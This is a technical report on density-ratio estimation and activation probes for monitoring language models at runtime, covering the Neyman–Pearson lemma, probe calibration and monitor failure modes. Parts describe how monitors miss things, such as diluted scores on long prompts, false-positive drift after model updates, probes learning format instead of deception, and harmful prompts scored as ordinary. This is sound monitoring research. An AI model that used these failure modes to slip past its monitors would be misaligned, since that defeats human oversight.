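# Density ratio estimation for runtime monitoring of model activations

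## What a density ratio is and how it could monitor activations

A density ratio is how many times more likely an observation is under one probability distribution than under another. Statisticians can estimate it from samples of both distributions without first estimating either distribution. Runtime monitoring of a neural network means computing a score from the network's internal state while it runs, and acting when the score is high. To use a density ratio as that score, developers can collect internal states from trusted use and from either use that went wrong or live traffic, then score each new state by the ratio between the two distributions. Turning the score into a usable alarm is harder, partly because the internal state of a large language model consists of thousands of numbers, and partly because an alarm can work badly even when the score it relies on is good.

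### Activations, scores and alarms

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the vector for one token has 3,584 entries at each layer and 100,352 across all layers.

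The usual way to monitor activations is with a probe, a small classifier that a developer trains on activations with known labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call probes a standard tool for watching language models in real time. Most are linear. In the version that Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, take as their starting point, one averages the activations over all tokens of a prompt to get a single vector $z$, then computes

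$$s = w_0 + w^\top z,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $w_0$. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, squeezes $s$ into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful.

Monitoring activations takes little extra computation, because the model computes them anyway and only the probe has to be added. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted for the same task, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The work informed the probes that Google put into user-facing versions of Gemini. The model computes activations from its input, so they cannot hold information about the outcome that the full input lacks, as Gao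 (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. But they hold that information in a form that a classifier can use with very little computation.

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. In the DeepMind set-up, if the probe's score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the system can run a mitigation instead of continuing with its answer. Below, "monitor" means the score together with the rule that turns it into an alarm. A tripwire is a monitor for which a single alarm stops the model's work or escalates it to a person or a stronger checker.

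At a given threshold, a monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and its true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, developers need very low false-positive rates. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared classifiers at settings that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. That rate would still mean a thousand refusals in every million harmless conversations.

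### The density ratio

Let $q$ be the probability density of the reference sample, meaning stored activations from trusted, ordinary use. Let $p$ be the density of the comparison sample, the activations one sets against the reference: known bad cases, or live traffic. (A density is probability per unit of volume, so it is high where activations crowd together.) The density ratio at an activation $x$ is

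$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A value of 1 means that $x$ is equally typical of both samples. A value of 50 means that it is fifty times more typical of the comparison sample, and a value near zero means that it is ordinary. The ratio is defined only where $q(x)$ is above zero. Conventions differ on which density goes in the numerator. For outlier detection, *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing* (Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues, 2009) puts the density of the regular data there, so outliers have ratios close to zero. This report uses the opposite convention, so a high ratio is always the suspicious one.

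The log-ratio, $\log r(x)$, is often easier to work with, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. It is zero where the two densities are equal, positive where $p$ is larger and negative where $q$ is larger. When several pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, their ratios multiply, so their log-ratios add. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses this sum, over the entries of a tokenizer's vocabulary, to judge whether a particular data set went into the tokenizer's training. Activations at neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so adding their log-ratios can count the same evidence several times.

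The average log-ratio over the comparison distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx,$$

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as they move apart. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes it.

Machine learning researchers took up density ratios to solve a different problem, covariate shift. This occurs when a model is trained on inputs from one distribution and used on inputs from another, while the correct output depends on the input in the same way. Examples arise in spam filtering, robot control and brain–computer interfaces. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) traces the remedy to work by Shimodaira in 2000. Each training example is weighted by the ratio of the new input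 density to the old one, so that the weighted training data represent the new distribution. The paper calls this ratio the "importance", and much of the theory of estimating it was developed to obtain these weights.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

An older reason to want the ratio applies directly to alarms. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson asked how best to decide which of two fully specified distributions an observation came from. Any decision rule can make two kinds of error, which for a monitor are false alarms and misses. They compared the choice to that of a court, which can convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one, and they left the balance between the two errors to whoever has to live with the consequences. Mathematically, one can fix the rate of one error and minimise the rate of the other.

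Their answer is to threshold the ratio. Pick a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and raise an alarm whenever

$$r(x) > t, \qquad \text{with } t \text{ chosen so that } \Pr_{x\sim q}\big(r(x) > t\big) = \alpha.$$

No other rule with a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$ has a higher true-positive rate.

If another region $B$ has the same false-positive rate as the region $A$ where the ratio exceeds $t$, then the parts of $A$ and $B$ outside their overlap have equal probability under $q$. Since $p$ is more than $t$ times $q$ throughout $A$ and at most $t$ times $q$ outside it, the part of $A$ outside the overlap has at least as much probability under $p$ as the part of $B$ outside it. The overlap adds the same probability to both, so $A$ has at least as much probability under $p$ as $B$.

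Suppose, for example, that each activation is reduced to a single number $x$, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and has mean 0 in harmless cases and mean 2 in bad cases. The log of the bad-to-harmless density ratio is then $2x - 2$, so the ratio is about 0.14 at $x = 0$, exactly 1 at $x = 1$, and about 55 at $x = 3$. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 2 nats. Because the ratio increases with $x$, thresholding the ratio is equivalent to thresholding $x$.

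| False-positive rate | Cut-off on $x$ | Ratio at the cut-off | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 3.6 | 63.9% |
| 1% | 2.326 | 14.2 | 37.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 65.4 | 13.8% |

No rule based on $x$ alone can improve on these rates. A simpler rule uses no information about the bad cases and flags any $x$ far from the harmless mean, in either direction. At a 5% false-positive rate, it flags $x$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 and catches 51.6% of the bad cases instead of 63.9%. Half of its false alarms come from values below −1.96, where bad cases almost never fall.

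Sometimes the best rule needs more than one cut-off on $x$. If bad cases in the example instead have mean 0, like harmless ones, but a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is high at both ends and low in the middle. At a 5% false-positive rate, the optimal rule flags both ends and catches 32.7% of bad cases, while a cut-off on large $x$ catches only 20.5%. A linear probe reading $x$ would also be limited to 20.5%.

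The lemma assumes that both distributions are known, but nobody knows the true density of a language model's activations. It also concerns one particular alternative. Neyman and Pearson showed that, for the mean of a normal distribution, a single cut-off is best against upward shifts of any size, but no rule is best against both upward and downward shifts. A monitor with the best possible ratio for one kind of bad behaviour is therefore not guaranteed to be the best against another. Neyman and Pearson wanted rules under which "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong", so the guarantee covers error rates over many decisions and doesn't establish whether a particular alarm is true.

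### Why not estimate the two densities and divide?

When we have only samples from $p$ and $q$, the standard approach for continuous or high-dimensional $x$ is to estimate the ratio directly, as *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) does with a classifier. In simple cases, such as when $x$ can take only a few values, we can instead estimate $p$ and $q$ separately from their samples and divide.

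One problem with estimating two densities and dividing them is that density estimation needs a lot of data. A common estimator places a small bump on every sample point and adds the bumps up. Sugiyama and colleagues note that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to keep the estimator's accuracy constant. Where $q$ is close to zero, dividing by it also turns a small error in its estimate into a large error in the ratio, and this is the region where a monitor should raise alarms.

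Estimating the two densities separately and then dividing also wastes effort. Both densities can be complicated while their ratio is simple, because whatever they have in common cancels. In a 2009 experiment, Sugiyama and colleagues drew 100 points from a standard normal distribution and 1,000 from the same distribution shifted by 1 along the first coordinate, in 1 to 20 dimensions. The true ratio is always $\exp(x_1 - \tfrac12)$, so only the first coordinate matters, but a density estimator has to model all of them. Over 100 runs at each setting, the error from dividing two density estimates rose sharply with dimension, while three methods that estimated the ratio directly mostly stayed far more accurate. One of these trained a classifier to tell the two samples apart, and the other two fitted a function to the ratio.

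This is good evidence against estimating the two densities separately and dividing them, but much weaker evidence that direct estimation works on activations. The test used twenty dimensions and a gentle shift, which is very different from 3,584 dimensions and an unknown difference between deceptive and honest answers.

### Ranking, ratio values and thresholds

Calling a monitor "accurate" can mean any of three things, and a monitor can do well on one while failing another.

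The first is ranking: bad cases should score above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac12 \Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

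Here $S^+$ is the score of a bad case and $S^-$ is the score of a harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Any strictly increasing function of $r$ ranks the cases in the same order and, with the threshold converted to match, raises the same alarms. Examples are the log-ratio, $r/(1+r)$ and, in the first Gaussian example, $x$ itself. A probe can therefore be an optimal monitor in the sense of the lemma even if no one has estimated a density ratio.

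AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including thousands that no operator would use. The first Gaussian example has an AUROC of 0.921 and, as the table shows, catches 63.9% of bad cases at a 5% false-positive rate. Gao built a monitor for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an AI agent reads, and it reached almost the same AUROC, 0.922. At the threshold that Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 test cases in which an attack succeeded. (The budget applied to whole cases of ten attempts each, which is stricter than 5% of single attempts.)

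The second demand is that the ratio's value be correct, which matters when someone wants to interpret a score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is bad equal the ratio times the odds before seeing the activation. If one case in 10,000 is bad, an activation with a ratio of 65.4, the strictest cut-off in the table, has about a 0.65% probability of being bad. An estimator that overstates every ratio tenfold would still rank all cases correctly but would put that probability at 6.1%. Adding log-ratios across observations and reweighting old data to stand in for new data also require correct values.

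Third, the monitor needs a threshold that gives the intended false alarm rate during use. An operator can set one without correct ratio values by scoring a fresh batch of harmless activations and putting the threshold where 1% of the scores exceed it. The false alarm rate then stays at 1% only if harmless scores keep the same distribution. Suppose every score in the first Gaussian example, harmless or bad, later rises by 1. The ranking does not change, so the AUROC stays at 0.921, but the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 9.2%.

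Updating a language model can sharply raise a monitor's false-positive rate even when its AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying language model, using 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUROC in their main comparison moved by more than 0.0058. Better initial estimation would not have prevented this, because a ratio that is exact for the old model's activations is still wrong for the new model's.

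## Which two sets of activations to compare

The meaning of a high density ratio depends on which two samples the developer compares. The developer can compare the trusted reference with known bad cases, live traffic, or a broad range of other text. The developer can also compare a recent window of activity with an earlier one.

### Known bad cases against ordinary cases

A developer who has examples of the behaviour to be caught can estimate the ratio used in the Neyman–Pearson lemma by comparing activations with and without that behaviour. Training a probe on labelled activations uses the same two samples. This design suits a tripwire because all the fitting happens before deployment and the finished monitor can score each activation separately.

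Bad examples are hard to find, especially when a model misbehaves rarely or hides it. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 bad examples, paired with either equally few ordinary examples or many (1,750 for detecting spam, 340 for detecting dishonest answers). For the five best probes, the larger ordinary set raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, but the gain almost vanished with 50 to 150 bad examples. The benefit was fragile even for spam, which is an easy concept for a language model. On text-message spam, which the probes had not trained on, the larger ordinary set slightly lowered the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding spam examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but tenfold and twentyfold expansion made the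 probes worse.

This design can miss bad behaviour that differs from the examples. Developers train many deception probes on activations from paired instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in such probes' performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of training data. Developers therefore have to decide which kinds of deception to catch before collecting examples.

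### Live traffic against a trusted reference

Live traffic needs no labels. Suppose that a share $s$ of it is anomalous, with density $a(x)$, and that the rest has the same density $q(x)$ as the reference. Live traffic then has density $p = (1-s)\,q + s\,a$, and dividing by $q$ gives

$$r(x) = (1-s) + s\,\frac{a(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A developer would like to know $a/q$, which measures how much more typical $x$ is of anomalies than of ordinary use. Since $r$ rises whenever $a/q$ does, both rank activations in the same order. A developer can therefore use $r$ to get this ranking without labelling any anomalies or knowing $s$.

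Particle physicists rely on the same fact to sort collision data. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, proved it for any two mixtures with different shares of the class of interest. If the shares are $f_1 > f_2$ and $L = a/q$, the ratio between the mixtures is

$$\frac{f_1 L + (1-f_1)}{f_2 L + (1-f_2)},$$

which increases with $L$. The live-traffic design is the case $f_2 = 0$. *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* (2026) extends the idea to more than two hidden classes, given several mixtures, and recovers the classes in collections of images.

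These results concern the exact ratio, and estimating it is hard when anomalies are rare. With one anomaly per 1,000 cases, the values are:

| $a/q$ | $r$ (live over reference) | $1/r$ (reference over live) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 1.009 | 0.991 |
| 65.4 | 1.064 | 0.940 |
| 1,000 | 1.999 | 0.500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 0.001 |

An activation ten times more typical of anomalies than of ordinary use thus has a ratio only 1% above that of an ordinary one. The 65.4 in the table is the cut-off for a 0.1% false-positive rate in the earlier Gaussian example. In samples of 10,000, about 11.4 live activations would exceed that cut-off, compared with 10 reference activations, and each count would vary by about 3 by chance. In samples of a million, the counts would be about 1,137 and 1,000, and each would vary by a little over 30. The excess stands out only in the larger samples,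 even though each activation in this example is a single number rather than a vector of thousands.

Metodiev and colleagues found the same dependence on sample size in simulations with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training examples. Classifiers trained on mixtures matched those trained on pure classes only when the samples were large and the mixtures differed enough in composition.

Statisticians call this design inlier-based outlier detection, where inliers are the ordinary cases, and they usually put the ordinary data in the numerator instead. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, put the live set in the denominator because it covers a wider range than the reference. Live traffic also contains ordinary cases, so $p$ is at least $(1-s)\,q$ everywhere and $1/r$ can never exceed $1/(1-s)$. Ordinary activations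 score near 1. Inverting the ratio only reverses the ranking, but it gives the estimator a bounded function to fit. A few enormous values can dominate the fit of an unbounded function. Inversion doesn't help separate rare anomalies, whose scores remain as close to the ordinary value as before.

Kanamori and colleagues tried the method on 12 benchmark data sets, treating one class as ordinary and adding 1% of the other class's test examples to the evaluation set. The best of four density-ratio estimators averaged an AUROC of 0.685, against 0.629 for the best method that did not use a ratio. Results varied widely between data sets, with logistic regression scoring 0.833 on one and 0.161 on another. In *Interpreting Outliers*, Yamada, Liu and Kaski (2017) placed 10 outliers, which differed in only two coordinates, among 100 ordinary points. This is a far larger share of outliers than a monitor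 would face. Every method could find them in low dimensions, but as the number of dimensions grew towards 100, the established methods did much worse than a new one that selects a few relevant coordinates for each point.

An operator also can't fit a ratio to live traffic until it arrives, so judging an input immediately requires a ratio fitted to earlier traffic. If a new kind of anomaly first appears today, the earlier traffic contained none of it, so $s$ was zero for that anomaly and the fitted ratio carries no information about it. Waiting for a batch that includes the input doesn't help much. One anomaly among 10,000 cases is a share of 0.0001, and an estimator flexible enough to produce a peak at that one point would also produce peaks at many ordinary points.

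The design is therefore better for reviewing logs than for stopping a model mid-task. It can pick out the strangest of yesterday's activations for a person to review, and any that turn out to be bad can become training examples for a probe. It can also help test whether the whole batch differs from the reference at all. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) notes that detecting contamination reduces to this kind of two-sample test when there are no observations of the contamination itself.

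### Ordinary data against a broad background

A developer with neither bad examples nor live traffic can still check whether an activation looks ordinary by estimating $q$ alone and flagging activations where it is low. This is equivalent to comparing $q$ with a constant density, and some researchers have made that comparison explicitly. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) describes a proposal by Steinwart to train a classifier to separate ordinary data from artificial points spread evenly over the same range.

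*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives a simple example of how a monitor that flags low density fails. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution.) Suppose ordinary data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies have the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation. The anomalies then cluster where $q$, the density of ordinary data, is highest, so the monitor will rate them as less anomalous than the ordinary data.

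This happens with real data as well. The image model in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) was trained on small pictures of clothes, but it assigned higher density to pictures of handwritten digits, mainly because they contain more black pixels. Using low density to detect the digits gave an AUROC of 0.091, far worse than chance. Dividing by the density from a second model, trained on randomly altered copies of the clothes pictures, raised the AUROC to 0.996 because it largely cancelled the effect of the black pixels.

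Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied the idea to activations. They averaged a model's final-layer activations over each input, then fitted one Gaussian to ordinary inputs, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and another to a broad collection of web text, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. Their score for an averaged activation $z$ is

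$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) \;-\; (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

If both Gaussians fit their data exactly, this difference equals twice the log-ratio of background to ordinary density, plus a constant. For a model that summarises BBC articles, the first term alone separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.651. Subtracting the background term raised the AUROC to 0.828, and a logistic classifier trained on the same two samples reached 0.997.

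Developers can fit this kind of monitor in advance and use it on one input at a time. But a high ratio means only that an activation resembles general web text more than ordinary use, and most web text is harmless. A bad case that looks like ordinary use will score low. In a translation experiment by Ren and colleagues, none of these scores separated legal texts from ordinary ones better than chance (0.5), except the first term alone, which reached 0.511. The legal texts shared more of their individual words with the model's training data than any other test set did. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to choose a background that works against many kinds of anomaly.

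### A recent window against an earlier one

Change-point detection looks for the moment when a stream of data starts to behave differently. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (Liu, Yamada and colleagues, 2012) estimates the density ratio between two adjacent windows, averages it into one number that measures how much their distributions differ, then slides both windows forward and repeats. The method uses a bounded variant of the ratio and adds the earlier-over-later and later-over-earlier scores, because a single direction can miss a change. When a signal's standard deviation fell from 2 to 1 and later returned to 2, the earlier-over-later score detected only the fall, and the later-over-earlier score detected only the return. This is because a wide distribution has far more probability in its tails than a narrow one, so the ratio becomes large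 only when the wide distribution is in the numerator.

This worked well on recordings from motion sensors, where the task was to find switches between activities such as walking and jogging. The average area under the curve was 0.977, against 0.944 for the best competing method that did not use density ratios. (Liu and colleagues counted false alarms as a share of all alarms, so these figures aren't comparable with AUROC elsewhere in this report.)

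Comparing adjacent windows of a stream requires no trusted reference, but the alarms arrive late. In an example from *Generalization of Change-Point Detection in Time Series Data* (Hushchyn and Ustyuzhanin, 2020), each window holds 500 samples and the data change at time 1,000. The score starts to rise then and peaks at time 1,500, when the windows lie on opposite sides of the change. It falls as the earlier window fills with changed data, and by time 2,000 the two windows are alike again. If a model started misbehaving and continued, it would therefore trigger one burst of high scores, after which the monitor would treat the misbehaviour as normal. A change gradual enough to leave adjacent windows similar might never trigger an alarm.

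The score also describes a whole window rather than a single input, so averaging can hide rare events. In the Gaussian example, if one case in 1,000 in the later window is bad, the KL divergence from the earlier window is about 0.00002 nats, compared with 2 nats between purely bad and purely harmless cases. The method is much better at detecting changes that affect most of the traffic, such as a new system prompt or a broken component.

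### Differences in topic and format

A density ratio estimator fits any difference between its two samples, including differences unrelated to harm. Suppose one in 1,000 live cases is an anomaly, and ordinary users ask about tax returns 10% more often than in the reference sample. Ordinary activations on that topic then have a live-to-reference density ratio of $0.999 \times 1.1 \approx 1.099$. An activation that is 100 times as likely among anomalies as in ordinary use has the same ratio.

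Labelled samples have this problem too. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes meant to show whether a language model's activations reveal that it is being tested. These probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from real chat prompts. When Devbunova rewrote chat prompts as benchmark-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It classified none of a set of conversational test items as tests, so it had learned to detect the format.

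To see what a matched control does, let $f$ be the format of an input, and suppose the activation $x$ reveals it. The log-ratio then splits into two parts:

$$\log r(x) = \log\frac{p(f)}{q(f)} + \log\frac{p(x \mid f)}{q(x \mid f)}.$$

If each format is equally common in both samples, the first term is zero and only differences within a format remain. Devbunova did this by training on tests and chats, each in both structured and free-form text. Errors on the rewritten chats fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and the probe classified every conversational test item correctly. But the conversational tests and the chats came from different data sets, which also supplied the held-out prompts, so the new probe may partly be detecting which data set a prompt came from.

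Deception probes need a similar check. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) took probes trained to separate honest from deceptive instructions and tested them on inserted responses that stated nothing true or false. The probes still separated the two instructions, although there was no lie to detect. A high AUROC on such data shows that activations reflect which instruction the model received, not that the model is lying.

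Matching by topic can remove useful evidence. If requests for help with a weapon mostly mention chemistry, equalising the share of chemistry in both samples discards that signal. Whether to keep it depends on whether the link between topic and harm will hold when the monitor is in use, and on how many false alarms from chemistry students the operator will accept. Matching is also limited to features that developers have thought of and can measure.

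### Inputs unlike either sample

The ratio of bad to ordinary density shows which of two samples an activation resembles more, even if it resembles neither. In the Gaussian example the log-ratio is $2x - 2$, so an activation at $x = -10$ has a ratio of about $e^{-22}$ and looks overwhelmingly harmless. But it lies ten standard deviations from the harmless mean, where neither sample would contain any points. With real activations, the estimate in such a region depends entirely on the shape of the function the developer chose to fit.

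Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test models. These test prompts differ from both the academic questions and the everyday chats in the training data. Both probes classified all 920 as ordinary use.

One remedy is to run a second monitor that compares ordinary data with a broad background. If the background in the Gaussian example has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the background-to-ordinary ratio at $x = -10$ is above $10^{20}$, so the activation stands out clearly. But the second monitor also produces false alarms. If each threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate, the pair can flag up to 2% of harmless cases.

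## Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A common way to estimate the density ratio between the two samples is to train a classifier to tell them apart. Probes on activations are classifiers of this kind, so many of them already estimate a density ratio.

### From predicted probability to density ratio

Take $n_p$ activations from the comparison sample and label them 1, then take $n_q$ from the reference sample and label them 0. Train a function $D(x)$, the predicted probability that $x$ came from the comparison sample, to minimise the logistic loss

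$$-\sum_{\text{comparison}} \log D(x)\;-\sum_{\text{reference}} \log\big(1-D(x)\big).$$

With large samples, activations near $x$ contribute to this loss in proportion to

$$-\,n_p\,p(x)\log D(x)\;-\;n_q\,q(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $D/(1-D) = n_p\,p/(n_q\,q)$, and therefore

$$r(x)=\frac{n_q}{n_p}\cdot\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}.$$

This holds exactly only if $D$ can represent the required function and training finds the minimum. Taking logarithms gives $\log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log r + \log\frac{n_p}{n_q}$. The left side is the log-odds, which a probe computes before applying the sigmoid. The sample sizes therefore only shift the probe's score by a constant, $\log\frac{n_p}{n_q}$.

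Suppose a developer trains on 500 bad cases and 50,000 harmless ones, and the classifier gives an activation a 0.395 probability of being bad. The odds are 0.395/0.605, or about 0.65, and multiplying by 100 gives a ratio of about 65. That is the cut-off for a 0.1% false-positive rate in the earlier Gaussian example, even though the probability is below 0.5. Trained on equal samples, the classifier would have given the same activation a probability of 0.985. Many training programs can weight the two classes equally, which has the same effect. A developer who uses that option and still multiplies by 100 will overstate every ratio a hundredfold.

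Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, use equal samples and write the classifier as $r/(1+r)$, so that training fits $r$ itself. They note that some other classification losses recover the ratio only up to an unknown constant factor. (Logistic loss belongs to a wider family, the Bregman divergences, which the next section covers.)

Some uses don't need the constant. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* trains a classifier to distinguish an image network's embeddings of real pictures from those of generated ones, then uses the gradient of the log-ratio to steer the generator. The constant doesn't affect the steering because its gradient is zero. Steering substantially reduced the measured distance between the two sets of embeddings but didn't clearly change the pictures.

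### The linear probe as a log-ratio

Suppose that both samples follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The terms quadratic in $x$ cancel, leaving

$$\log r(x)= w^\top x + w_0,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_p-\mu_q),$$

with $w_0=-\tfrac12\big(\mu_p^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_p-\mu_q^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_q\big)$. This is the formula for a linear probe. With means 0 and 2 and a variance of 1, it gives the log-ratio $2x-2$ from the earlier example.

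The inverse covariance matters because activations have correlated entries. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and bad cases differ only in having a mean of 1 instead of 0 on the first, the weights are 2.78 on the first and −2.22 on the second. The second coordinate has the same mean in both samples, but it predicts much of the ordinary variation in the first, and subtracting that variation makes the difference in means easier to detect. Using both coordinates gives an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.760 for the first alone.

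Logistic regression fits $w$ and $w_0$ directly, which is 3,585 numbers for 3,584-entry activations. A developer could instead estimate $\Sigma$ and invert it, but $\Sigma$ has about 6.4 million distinct entries. Logistic regression also works when the activations aren't Gaussian, as long as the log density ratio is close to linear.

### What polynomial and neural-network probes add

If the covariances differ, the log-ratio gains a quadratic term, $-\tfrac12 x^\top(\Sigma_p^{-1}-\Sigma_q^{-1})x$. In the earlier example, where bad cases had the same mean as harmless ones but twice the standard deviation, the log-ratio is $\tfrac38x^2-\log 2$. A linear probe cannot represent this function, but adding an $x^2$ term lets it do so exactly.

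A full quadratic term on 3,584 entries needs another 6.4 million weights. The polynomial probes of Oldfield and colleagues keep the number down by building the term from a limited set of directions $u_1,\dots,u_K$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,(u_k^\top z)^2 .$$

With 64 directions, the quadratic term has about 229,000 weights and can represent a quadratic difference along at most 64 directions. Higher-order terms use cubes and higher powers in the same way. Training fits an ordinary linear probe, freezes it, and then adds one term at a time. At runtime, the monitor can stop after any term that gives a probability close enough to 0 or 1, so most inputs need little more computation than a linear probe. The probabilities therefore need to be accurate as well as correctly ranked, because an overconfident linear term would stop the calculation on inputs that needed later terms.

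Oldfield and colleagues trained these probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to evade detection. On some of the four language models they tested, the probes were up to 10% more accurate than linear probes on particular kinds of harmful prompt, and up to 6% more accurate than neural-network probes of the same size. These figures measure how well the probes classify prompts, not how closely they estimate the ratio.

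A small neural network can fit log-ratios of many more shapes, but its results depend on the random seed used in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data. This lowered their weighted error rate by an average of only 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical run. The choice of design mattered more. A typical run had an error of 6.4% for a linear probe that averages over tokens and 2.5% for the best design.

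Much of the difference came from how the probe combines tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes such weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

| Detector | False positives on long ordinary prompts | Missed long attacks | Weighted error, all tests |
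|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Selected probe (windows of ten tokens) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Attention-trained probe, highest token score per head | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

Averaging token scores dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest token score tends to give longer harmless prompts higher scores, because they contain more tokens that could score high. If token scores were independent draws from the harmless distribution in the Gaussian example, the highest of 900,000 would typically correspond to a ratio above 1,700. A ratio learned on short prompts therefore isn't necessarily accurate on long ones, even if the probe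 can process them. Training on long prompts helped, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

### Why a good classifier can give bad ratios

A classifier with a fixed threshold only has to put each activation on the correct side of the threshold, whereas a ratio estimate needs the correct log-odds everywhere. Suppose a probe's log-ratios are all 1.5 times too large. The ranking and AUROC stay the same, but a true ratio of 65.4 is estimated as 529. If one case in 10,000 is bad, the implied probability that a case with this ratio is bad rises from 0.65% to 5.0%. If the log-ratios are instead half their correct size, the estimated ratio is 8.1 and the implied probability is 0.08%.

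Log-ratios that are too large are a form of overconfidence. They tend to occur when a probe has many weights relative to its training examples, because the probe then fits chance differences between the two samples that won't recur in new data.

The extreme case is separable data, where some linear boundary puts every training example on the correct side. Unregularised logistic regression then has no finite solution, because doubling the weights of a separating boundary makes every correct prediction more confident and so always lowers the loss. This can easily happen with activations. Barring exact coincidences, a linear boundary in 3,584 dimensions can separate any 3,585 points, however they are labelled. The larger spam training sets of Tyagi and Heimersheim, with 1,750 ordinary examples and up to ten bad ones, would fall well within that limit.

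If all reference activations are at −1 and equally many comparison activations are at +1, a classifier weight of 1 gives a ratio of 2.7 at +1, a weight of 5 gives 148, and a weight of 10 gives about 22,000. All three weights classify the data perfectly, and which weight a developer gets depends on when training stops.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights. In a typical recipe, *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) scales activations to length 1, balances the classes, and minimises $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ plus $C$ times the logistic loss, with $C=1$. In the example above, this gives a finite ratio at +1, but the ratio grows with the number of training examples, from 5.1 with 10 examples to 29 with 100 and 190 with 1,000, although the activations sit at the same two points each time. The penalty does no harm if the probe only has to find the right side of a boundary,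 as in that paper. But the settings largely determine the estimate of how much more likely an activation is under $p$ than under $q$.

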